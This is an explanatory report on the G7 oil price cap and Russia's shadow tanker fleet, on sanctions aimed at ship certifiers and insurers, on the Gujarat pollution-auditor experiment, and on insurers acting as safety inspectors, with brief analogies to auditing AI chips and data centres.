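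Kilian and colleagues still think the cap helped by persuading the EU to drop the full services ban, which might otherwise have caused a surge in oil prices and a global slowdown. The cap also made Russia spend money on tankers that it could have spent on the war.

About a year after the sanctions began, the gap between Urals and Brent, the usual benchmark for world prices, had narrowed and settled at around $15, according to the estimate Cardoso and colleagues use. That is roughly the extra cost of the longer voyages, which suggests that most of the discount from weak bargaining had gone.

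### How a tighter cap can speed up the shadow fleet

Cardoso and colleagues argue that lowering the cap and policing it harder could leave Russia slightly better off, because doing so would make the shadow fleet grow faster.

In their model Russia has two ways to export oil. It can use Western services and receive the cap price, or it can use its own fleet and receive the world price less $15 for the longer routes and poorer services. The fleet has limited room, and adding tankers costs money. In each quarter Russia earns:

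profit = cap price × Western-serviced sales + (world price − $15) × shadow-fleet sales − production costs − cost of new tankers

In the model, Russia chooses these quantities to maximise its profits over twenty years, discounted at 15% a year. Production costs range from $17 for the first barrel to $80 for the last when Russia exports 7.4 million barrels a day, its pre-war level. The fleet starts with room for 2 million barrels a day. The researchers chose the cost of expanding it so that it reaches 5.2 million after two years, in line with figures from the International Energy Agency.

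With a $60 cap, Russia stops adding exports when the next barrel would cost $60 to produce, which happens at about 5 million barrels a day. The missing oil pushes the world price to roughly $97. Oil on the shadow fleet then earns about $82 a barrel, $22 more than oil sold at the cap, and this gap is the incentive to buy another tanker. With a $50 cap, the same equations show exports falling to about 3.9 million barrels a day while Russia still needs Western services. The world price rises to about $107, and the gap nearly doubles to $42 a barrel.

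A lower cap therefore reduces what Russia earns on oil sold with Western services but increases what it earns on oil sold without them. Once the fleet carries enough of the exports, the gain exceeds the loss. The researchers treat a full services ban as an extremely low cap. Russia earns $5.5 billion in the first quarter under a ban, compared with $8.9 billion under the $60 cap. By the second quarter it earns more under the ban, $11.7 billion compared with $10.6 billion.

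Stricter policing works the same way. If inspectors rarely check, Russia can sell above the cap on Western-insured ships and has less need for its own tankers, so checking every cargo leads it to build the fleet sooner. The table compares the long-run effects.

| Change in policy | Effect on the present value of Russia's profits |
|---|---|
| $60 cap instead of no sanctions | Down about 25% |
| Full services ban instead of the $60 cap | Up about 2% |
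| Removing 31% of the fleet in the third year, with lax policing of the cap | Down 1.9% |
| Removing 39% of the fleet in the third year, with perfect policing | Up 1.2% |
| Removing the whole fleet in the third year and preventing its return | Down 40% |

The last three rows count profits from the third year onwards. Removing tankers harms Russia when Western ships take over the cargoes, because oil that had sold at the world price then sells for less. If Western ships don't take them over, the world price jumps and Russia may gain more on its remaining oil than it loses.

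In this model, the cap that would have hurt Russia most was $69.35, higher than the one the coalition chose. The exact level matters little, because any cap from $34 to $69 gives nearly the same result, and the paper concludes that the heated debate over the level was unwarranted. The model also ranks the cap as more harmful to Russia than a ban, but a ban would hurt slightly more if world demand for oil responded about twice as strongly to price. The model holds other countries' production constant, which was a poor description of 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz. The table's last row supports a firmer conclusion, that sanctions on a service do far more damage when the target cannot replace it, and that small changes in strictness matter little once it can.

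### The case for strict enforcement

*A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources* (Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram, 2024) is more favourable to the cap. It uses a model to suggest that Russia might respond by pumping more oil. Critics had feared that Russia would pump less and drive up the world price.

A large exporter with market power normally holds back some oil to raise the price of everything it sells. If a cap fixes the price it receives, it gains nothing by holding oil back. The exporter in the model is also short of finance and needs a steady income, so when each barrel brings in less, it may have to sell more barrels to pay its bills. Johnson and colleagues say in an earlier version that its supply can therefore rise as the price falls. A well-designed cap could then both reduce Russia's income and stabilize the oil market.

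All of this weakens if much of the oil escapes the cap. An exporter that can sell some of its oil at the world price regains a reason to keep that price high. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Johnson and colleagues count the G7 cap among the leaky ones and conclude that weak enforcement gives governments a worse trade-off between hurting the exporter and keeping the market stable.

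The two teams disagree about enforcement mainly because they treat the shadow fleet differently. Johnson and colleagues take its size as fixed, so tighter policing leaves Russia with more oil that it must sell at the cap. In the model of Cardoso and colleagues, tighter policing gives Russia a reason to buy ships. Johnson and colleagues also assume that Russia uses its influence over the world price, while Cardoso and colleagues assume that Russia takes the price as given. When Cardoso and colleagues instead let Russia control the price completely, a tighter cap no longer helped Russia, but the level of the cap still made very little difference. Johnson and colleagues also include uncertain prices and Russia's need for cash, which Cardoso and colleagues leave out.

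Treating the fleet as fixed is a fair approximation over a few months, because Russia cannot find hundreds of tankers at once, but it is clearly wrong over several years. Johnson and colleagues named the growth of the fleet as a subject for further work. A coalition that expected a short war had good reason to enforce the cap strictly from the first day, but the coalition did not do so. The US Treasury announced a major enforcement drive only in January 2025, acknowledging that its earlier efforts had fallen short.

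### The shadow fleet in 2026

Russia now routinely uses the shadow fleet to export oil. In October 2026, tankers under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026). Tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 37%, and shadow tankers not yet under sanctions carried the rest.

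That 37% is well above the 16% that Bloomberg counted in April 2024, but Bloomberg counted only insurance from the International Group, while Wickenden includes any ship with a Western owner or insurer. Some of the increase may still be real. The EU had placed more than 670 ships on its sanctions list by July 2026, and Cardoso and colleagues predict that Western ships will take over some cargoes when governments remove shadow tankers. Ship-tracking data do not show whether those cargoes sold below the cap.

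More of the shadow fleet now also sails under the Russian flag. In October 2026, 62 Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47% of the fleet's oil, up from 20 tankers and 6% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of shadow vessels sailing under false flags fell from 112 to 40. MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* reports that Ukraine's government believes owners choose the Russian flag to deter Western navies from boarding. European countries temporarily seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in 2026.

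Russia has probably spent more than $10 billion on building the fleet, according to a European Commission review of the cap that went to EU governments on 24 November. The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026) describes the review. Ten billion dollars is a tenth of what Russia earned from crude exports in 2025 alone, so the cost is bearable when spread over nearly four years. Russia also pays extra shipping costs on every barrel.

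Russia's oil earnings in 2026 depended far more on war in the Middle East than on the cap. The United States attacked Iran in February, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and buyers competed for the remaining oil. Russian crude revenue rose from $6 billion in February to $11.3 billion in March and, after a dip in the summer, to $14.5 billion in September. Revenue for the first nine months was $102 billion, more than the $101 billion earned in all of 2025. Wickenden found that seaborne crude earned Russia €352 million a day in October, the most in records going back to January 2022.

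The Commission argues that Russia would have gained still more without the cap. It estimates that revenue from seaborne crude would have been $30 billion higher, and revenue from refined products since March $10 billion to $15 billion higher. The Commission is judging its own policy, and its estimates are hard to reconcile with the Dallas Fed finding that the cap barely moved prices in 2023. However, the EU's cap is now lower and market prices are higher than in 2023, so a compliant cargo is much cheaper than one sold freely. Wickenden calculates that a $30 cap, with lower caps on products, would have cut October's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter, or €3.4 billion, if it were fully enforced, but no version of the cap has been.

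### From price checks to sanctions on insurers

The coalition no longer has a single cap. Britain lowered its cap on crude to $47.60 on 2 September 2025. The Maritime Executive's *EU Calls for Maritime Service Ban Targeting Russia's Shadow Tanker Fleet* (2026) reports that the EU began to set its own cap by a formula in January 2026. The formula was to adjust the cap every six months, but the closure of Hormuz would presumably have raised it just as Russia's earnings were rising. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) explains that the EU suspended the adjustments in July so that Russia would not benefit. The EU's cap stays at $44.10 until 15 July 2027 unless the EU reviews it earlier.

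The United States has not lowered its cap from $60, so for an insurer with business on both sides of the Atlantic, a cargo at $55 a barrel is within the American cap but above the European one. In October 2026 President Trump announced that Russia would supply more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and world markets. The US Treasury then temporarily allowed some dealings in Russian diesel that its sanctions had blocked, as the Slovenian news site 24ur reported in *Tanker z ruskim dizlom obrnil, EU pred prepovedjo še povečuje uvoz plina*. None of the diesel appears to have reached an American port. New Jersey's governor warned port operators that a federal import ban still applied, and several tankers turned towards other countries.

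In February 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the price cap with a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude, roughly the plan the EU had dropped in 2022. Member states wrote a legal basis for the ban into their 20th package of sanctions. They had not decided to activate it by the end of July, according to *EU Sanctions*, a circular to West P&I's members (Paulson, 2026). A ban would be easier for insurers to follow, since they would need to know only where the oil came from, not its price. It would also push the cargoes that still use Western services towards the shadow fleet, or off the market when oil was already scarce.

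The EU has also targeted the firms that replaced Western insurers. On 16 November it froze the assets of Balance Insurance, a Moscow company it accuses of insuring the Garuda, a tanker already under sanctions. Schuler (2026), in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, reports that the same round sanctioned shipowners, managers and financiers, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Oman, the Seychelles and China. These sanctions do not require anyone to verify a price, but a Moscow insurer with few assets or customers in Europe has little to lose from them.

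A week later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a ban on every tanker insured in Russia. PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026) notes that the Commission did not explain how it would enforce the ban or whether it would allow exemptions. FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers Amid Ukraine War* (2026) reports that the Commission has not defined "insured in Russia". The definition matters because a foreign insurer might pass most of the risk to a Russian reinsurer, much as Iran's Kish P&I Club relied on an Iranian state body.

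The ban's immediate reach looks modest. KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, tracked 166 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in August and identified Russian insurance for 52 of them. S&P Global found no oil or chemical tankers with Russian insurance among the ships that unloaded in the Netherlands in November, and its analyst expects no material effect at first. A tanker sailing from the Baltic to India does not have to enter an EU port. The ban would matter more if coastal states used it as grounds to stop passing ships, but the proposal so far does not settle that.

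All 27 EU member states must approve the package. Officials hope for agreement by the end of the year, though disputes delayed a package by several weeks earlier in 2026, according to Defence24's *EU's 22nd sanctions proposal targets former soldiers, banks and sports*. On 4 December some 40 countries met in Paris to discuss a related proposal to penalise anyone who provides flags, insurance or port services to ships bringing fuel into Russia. Ukrainian drones have damaged so many refineries that Russia, once the largest exporter of seaborne diesel, plans to import more fuel. Some EU states oppose the penalties, and diplomats warned that they could hit South Korea and Turkey, which the coalition counts as allies.

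## Classification societies and the problem of inspectors paid by the inspected

Insurers seldom learn the price of a tanker's cargo, but they can learn the tanker's condition from a classification society, which sends surveyors aboard to examine it. Governments have also used these societies for sanctions, by getting them to withdraw certificates from Iranian, North Korean and Russian ships. But most of Russia's main tanker fleet had a new certifier within about three months of the invasion of Ukraine.

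Another weakness of inspection is that the company being inspected usually chooses and pays the inspector. The best evidence on how much this matters and how to fix it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### What a society checks

In 1760, marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to get an independent opinion of the ships that owners asked them to cover. The committee graded each hull with a letter and each ship's equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words, which gave English the expression "A1", according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

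A classification society publishes rules for the strength of a ship's hull and the reliability of its engines, steering and power supply. Societies used to grade ships, but now a ship is either "in class" or out of it. The society reviews the plans of a new ship, and its surveyors visit the shipyard during construction and attend the sea trials. The ship then goes through a five-year cycle of surveys. An annual survey takes between a few hours and a few days. The renewal survey every fifth year can take several weeks, usually includes time out of the water, and may use ultrasound to measure how thick the steel still is. If an annual survey is more than three months late, the society automatically suspends the ship's class.

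Classification societies also work for governments. A flag state must make sure that its ships comply with international safety and pollution treaties, but many flag states lack the staff to inspect ships around the world. The treaties let them delegate the work to a "recognised organisation", which is usually a classification society.

When a ship loses class, the society informs the flag state, publishes the loss on its website and in a shipping database, and tells the ship's insurers if they ask. The flag state then generally cancels the ship's certificates for construction and equipment. Marine Link's *Russia Dropped from Ship Certification Body as Sanctions Bite* (2022) describes class as essential for getting insurance and entering ports. Insurers and port officials can look up a certificate far more easily than they can inspect a ship.

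A ship survey is limited to a visual examination and detailed checks of selected parts. IACS points out that a surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months, cannot examine the whole structure, and depends on the owner to report damage between visits. Surveys also don't cover who hired the ship or whose oil it carries. Arun Sharma, who heads the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass), told Reuters that his society might accept a ship with no Russian or Iranian links and see it carry Iranian oil the next day. "We don't have any control on that," he said, according to Business Standard's *India's ship certifier de-classed 235 vessels over sanctions since 2023*.

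A classification society can thus refuse a ship because of its owner or flag, which it learns from the paperwork, but it cannot police what the ship carries later. Similarly, an inspector who checked only a data centre's wiring and cooling would not learn whose models the chips were training.

### Withdrawing certificates as a sanction

Iran's tankers lost their foreign certifiers in 2012, around the time they lost their European insurers. The UN Security Council made a similar withdrawal from North Korea compulsory in March 2016, when Resolution 2270 required all member states to forbid their citizens and companies to class or insure North Korean-flagged ships. Both countries have their own classification societies, so their ships could still get certificates, but foreign insurers and ports had less reason to trust those certificates.

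The Russian case is better documented. On 11 March 2022 the IACS council withdrew the membership of Russia's state-owned society, the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which had belonged to IACS for more than fifty years. IACS is based in Britain, and its council acted after taking legal advice on sanctions, according to Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022). The decision needed the agreement of at least 75% of the members.

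Three days later the register told shipowners that their certificates were still valid. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Information (instruction) for shipowners following the IACS Council decision* (2022) argues that shipping treaties give IACS members no special status. Each flag state decides which societies may certify its ships, and 68 flag states recognised the Russian register. The register also counted about 150 classification societies worldwide, most of them outside IACS. Expulsion could hurt the register's reputation with insurers and ports but could not remove its legal authority.

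The EU did remove some of the register's legal authority by withdrawing its own recognition, which stopped member states from using the register for their ships. From 8 April 2023 it also closed its ports to ships with the register's certificates, with exceptions for cargoes such as food and medicine, according to the European Commission (2023). The port ban probably added little, because the EU had already barred Russian-flagged ships from its ports in April 2022. Of the 4,207 ships the register classes, 3,772 fly the Russian flag, according to court figures in UNN's *The EU Court rejected Russia's attempt to lift sanctions* (2026). By these figures, the ban on certificates newly affected only about 435 ships.

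On 4 November 2026 the EU's General Court upheld most of the measures against the Russian Maritime Register but annulled the withdrawal of its recognition. The Maritime Executive's *EU Court Upholds Restrictive Measures Imposed on Russian Maritime Register* (2026) reports that the judges thought a suspension would have worked as well. After a withdrawal, the register would have to apply for recognition again once sanctions ended, with no guarantee of getting it. PortNews' *EU court overturns decision to strip Russian ship classifier of recognition* (2026) reports that the port ban stays and that the withdrawal remains in effect for up to two months and ten days after the judgment.

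Western classification societies had meanwhile stopped serving Russian companies. TradeWinds reported that DNV of Norway, Lloyd's Register of Britain and the American Bureau of Shipping had dropped most of the international tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company. Most of those tankers moved to IRClass, another IACS member, in April and May 2022. Cyprus Mail's *Russian oil tankers get India safety cover via Dubai company* (2022) found that IRClass had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Sovcomflot subsidiary in Dubai.

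IRClass replied that it had classed no ships owned, flagged or managed by Russian companies, and declined to discuss the Dubai company's Russian parent. An IACS spokesman told Cyprus Mail that the association did not discuss its members' commercial activities. IACS had expelled the Russian register in March but did not object when another member took on much of the Russian fleet that spring. India also had a reason to keep the ships moving, since Russian crude made up about 16.5% of its oil imports in May 2022, up from about 1% in 2021.

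IRClass became stricter after the United States acted against particular ships. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned 14 tankers that IRClass had certified. By May IRClass had dropped 12 of them, and all 12 had moved to the Russian register, according to Insurance Journal. Most were anchored in Russian ports or sailing towards them. Losing IACS certification may have kept them out of some other ports, including Indian ones, but the American sanctions would have deterred many customers anyway.

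Between 2023 and June 2026, IRClass removed 235 ships, mostly oil tankers, totaling about 13 million gross tons. Sharma said IRClass no longer accepted ships under American, European or British sanctions. This was a substantial change for a certifier in a country that had not joined those sanctions. The policy was also easy to apply, since IRClass could check each ship against a published list instead of investigating cargoes.

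Many of the dropped ships could find another certifier, and Russia decides which society may inspect the shadow-fleet tankers that have moved to its flag. Withdrawal also creates a safety risk, because an old tanker that moves from a strict society to a lenient one may sail with defects that the strict society would have required its owner to repair.

### Who pays the surveyor

The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, even when the society is acting on behalf of a flag state. IACS calls its members independent because they have no commercial interest in owning, building, operating or insuring ships. But a surveyor who insists on expensive repairs may still lose the society a client.

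IACS has some protections against lenient surveys. Its members have agreed on a procedure for ships that move from one member to another, which should make it harder for owners to avoid a repair by switching societies within the association. Since the early 1990s, members have also had to follow an IACS quality scheme that checks whether each society has a proper management system. This is useful, but it is different from sending a second surveyor to a ship to check whether the first reported truthfully.

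The threat of a lawsuit might also keep surveyors careful, though courts reached different results after two tanker disasters. The *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted the coast with heavy fuel oil. In September 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction for pollution and held it liable for damages together with the oil company Total and others. RINA's fine was €175,000, but the damages came to about €200 million. The court found that RINA had been reckless and so could not rely on the treaty that normally directs claims to the shipowner.

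The *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain in November 2002. Spain filed suit in New York against the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had certified the ship. In August 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for the society, holding that even if it owed Spain a duty not to act recklessly, Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness.

Together, the rulings suggest that a society can face a ruinous claim if a court finds it reckless, but faces much less risk for ordinary carelessness. IACS maintains that a class certificate states only that a ship meets the society's rules and doesn't guarantee that it is safe or seaworthy. Also, most surveys that are lenient never lead to a disaster, so no court hears about them.

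### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that companies hired their auditors directly in every audit market they knew of. They persuaded Gujarat's pollution regulator to create a market where companies did not.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, while factories paid an average of 24,000. Some people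 in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform lasted for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
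- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

For the accuracy bonus, the researchers calculated each auditor's error on each pollutant:

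error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the errors separately for water and air pollutants, then weighted the two averages equally. A score of zero meant a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

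Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at factories in the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

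| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: repeat readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: false reports of compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| All pollutants: average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

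Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution under the reformed rules, where its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Higher pay alone cannot explain it either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks would have kept the raise and continued to invent figures.

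About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

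Factories only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, which probably explains this pattern. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers argue that these readings were genuine, citing the same factories' records of violations.

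The researchers also tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The effects might fade if the people doing the repeat measurements began to collude with the auditors. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

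### Audits of factories that supply global brands

Retailers and clothing brands have used private auditors since the 1990s to check pay, safety and pollution at their suppliers. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) reviews two decades of research and concludes that these audits generally fail to find or correct problems. An early study found that factory audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed many major issues and gave a false picture of compliance with local law. Interviews with people in the industry, focused on consumer goods factories in China, also supported the paper's conclusion.

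In these audits, the brand that buys from the factory often pays the auditor, rather than the factory itself. Having someone other than the inspected company pay helps only if the new payer wants to know the truth. A brand may want proof that it has looked for abuses more than it wants to learn of any, since bad news could damage its reputation or force it to find another supplier. LeBaron and colleagues describe companies that commission lenient audits and control what the auditors look at.

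These auditors also have little power. They cannot make a factory owner open a locked door or drawer, and they cannot protect a worker who speaks up. Their reports usually remain confidential to the client. Government inspectors can impose fines and start prosecutions, but they may rarely visit. According to one American study cited by LeBaron and colleagues, an employer would have to operate for 1,000 years to have even a 1% chance of a Labor Department audit.

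Other studies, some by industry and campaign groups, have found limited improvements in certain sectors. The evidence against these audits also comes mostly from interviews and case studies, with no random assignment, so it cannot show how much of the failure comes from who pays and how much from the auditors' weak powers. It still casts doubt on whether requiring more audits would by itself help.

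### Remedies that fit the evidence

The Gujarat results give the strongest support to combining the remedies. If a regulator pays auditors from a central fund but lets companies choose them, an auditor can still win work through a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee does not cover an honest inspection. Without repeat measurements, a company can bribe the auditor it gets. Duflo and colleagues base this reasoning on economic theory because their sample was too small to test each change alone.

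Under port state control, officials of the country a ship visits inspect it themselves, which is the nearest thing shipping has to a repeat measurement. A classification society whose certified ships keep failing these inspections will find it harder to claim that its surveys are sound. Governments could go further by assigning surveyors for the work that flag states delegate. Many flag states would have to agree to this, because an owner could otherwise avoid a strict surveyor by registering the ship under another flag.

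Some details would have to change for more complicated businesses. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who needs months to understand a client's accounts should probably keep the assignment for several years. The same may be true for the auditor of a data centre with thousands of customers. The auditor would also need the right to enter the premises and see the records, which many supply-chain auditors lack, and a duty to send findings to the regulator.

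Governments can also do the inspecting themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, and finds that public bodies did more of the auditing where possible harm to outsiders was high, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the checks expensive. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models. They would leave many audits of companies' governance and security to private firms, possibly appointed from a pool, under public oversight. The study does not assess how well the auditing works in each industry.

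None of these reforms would have stopped Sovcomflot from finding a new certifier for its tankers. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, could not choose a different regulator, and theirs was willing to act, having cut off utilities to about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest inspection is most useful to a government that controls something the inspected company cannot get elsewhere. The proposed export auditors for AI chips would have this advantage if importers could not get chips without being audited.

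Repeat measurements are also possible only if the thing being measured still exists. A second inspector can examine the same hull or read the same chip's serial number a week later, but can check what the chip computed last month only if someone has kept reliable logs.

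## Insurers as inspectors in fire safety, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Insurers have a financial reason to check on their clients because they pay for the clients' accidents, whereas an auditor who passes a dirty factory usually loses nothing when it pollutes. Fire insurers backed the testing of electrical goods for this reason, and American nuclear insurers send engineers into the plants they cover. Cyber insurers did much less, and for years mostly asked clients to fill in a form. Insurers in all three industries were trying to prevent events that would cost them money, but a breach of export controls need not cost an insurer anything.

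### What an insurer can do about a careless client

Insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers have several ways to counter it, and *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that these can work better than government rules.

An insurer can charge careful clients less. Writing for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of American car insurers, who often take 20% off the premium if the owner fits a transmitter that helps recover the car if it is stolen. An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of the policy, exclude certain losses, require the client to pay the first part of any claim, send an inspector, or turn the client away. Checking every application is expensive, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only the clients who later make a claim. If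 a client lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

Suppose a chemical warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. Sprinklers would cut the chance to 0.4% and cost $30,000 a year. They would prevent an average of $60,000 of damage a year, so they are worth having. But the company that owns the warehouse has only $1 million to lose. The sprinklers would save the company an average of just $6,000 a year, so it doesn't buy them.

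Now suppose the law requires the company to buy insurance for the full $10 million. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year in claims without sprinklers and $40,000 with them. If the insurer passes on the difference in lower premiums, the company can save $60,000 by spending $30,000 on sprinklers.

The insurer needs three things to do this. It needs loss data to know how much sprinklers reduce the risk. It must be able to observe whether the sprinklers are installed and switched on. Otherwise it must charge the same premium with or without them, and the company has no reason to buy them. It also has to be exposed to most of the loss, because a policy that paid only the first $1 million would support a discount of just $6,000.

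*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm where companies were already taking too little care, for instance because they could never pay for a catastrophe. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which gives him an interest in the answer, although he states that the company did not fund the research. His evidence includes an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them. These drivers were already safer than average and became 30% safer still.

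### Fire insurers and the testing of electrical goods

When Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. A brick house is less likely to set fire to the house next door, and most of that benefit goes to an insurer that covers the whole street rather than to the house's owner.

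Electricity was a new hazard that insurers did not understand well. In 1894 fire insurers backed a testing body called the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Property insurers also paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that the insurance industry developed many of the standards for fire prevention and building codes, which builders, courts and lawmakers later adopted. Some of the insurers' rules therefore came to bind people who had never bought a policy from them.

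Electrical goods suited this kind of testing. A laboratory can overload one lamp until it catches fire, and other lamps of the same design should behave similarly. The result stays useful for years because faulty wiring does not adapt to the test.

Neither Weil nor Trout gives a figure for how many fires the insurers prevented, and the number is hard to estimate because better materials and fire brigades would also have reduced losses. Workplace injuries are better documented. After American law made employers clearly liable for these injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery explains part of that fall, but Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based each employer's premium on its own injury record, especially at larger firms.

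Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products. The same arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat. Weil thinks it works for UL because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they want a strict test. Buyers would not have that incentive if a product mainly harmed people other than its buyers and sellers.

### Three sets of inspectors in American nuclear plants

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record to base a price on. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required plant owners to carry insurance and limited what they could owe after an accident. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, in which each member takes a fixed share of every policy. The pool initially offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had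 been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The insurers supplied much of the report's chapter on insurance.

Congress later added a second layer of cover, for which all the reactor owners are liable together. These are the amounts available after an accident at a large plant, as set out by the Congressional Research Service (2025) and in the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

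| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurance pool | $500 million |
| Shared liability | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million for each reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

If an accident did $3 billion of damage, the pool would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners across the country would share the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. Their liability is capped at about $16.3 billion in total.

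Shared liability gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, but a careful owner pays as much per reactor as a careless one. Owners also do not have to pay for damage above the cap, which weakens their reason to prevent an extreme accident.

The pool had to set its premiums largely by judgement. The main factors are usually the reactor's size and the number of people and value of property nearby. The pool also considers the reactor's design and adjusts the premium for its operating record, including releases of radiation and problems with the regulator. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in more than $300 million a year, so even a doubled premium would be a small cost.

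The pool sets aside about three-quarters of the premium for ten years, then refunds an amount that is larger when the whole industry has fewer claims. By 2018 it had returned $782 million, or about 62% of the money set aside between 1957 and 2008. The refund gives owners another modest reason to care about safety at other plants.

Inspection probably matters more than price. The pool's engineers visit plants, recommend changes and collect information for setting premiums. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, these visits are in addition to those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The engineers' findings also help determine a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this rating tends to agree with the NRC's reports and with the industry body's usually confidential safety index.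 The insurers' inspectors therefore seem to be measuring real differences in safety, although they keep in touch with the other two bodies and may partly be repeating what they hear.

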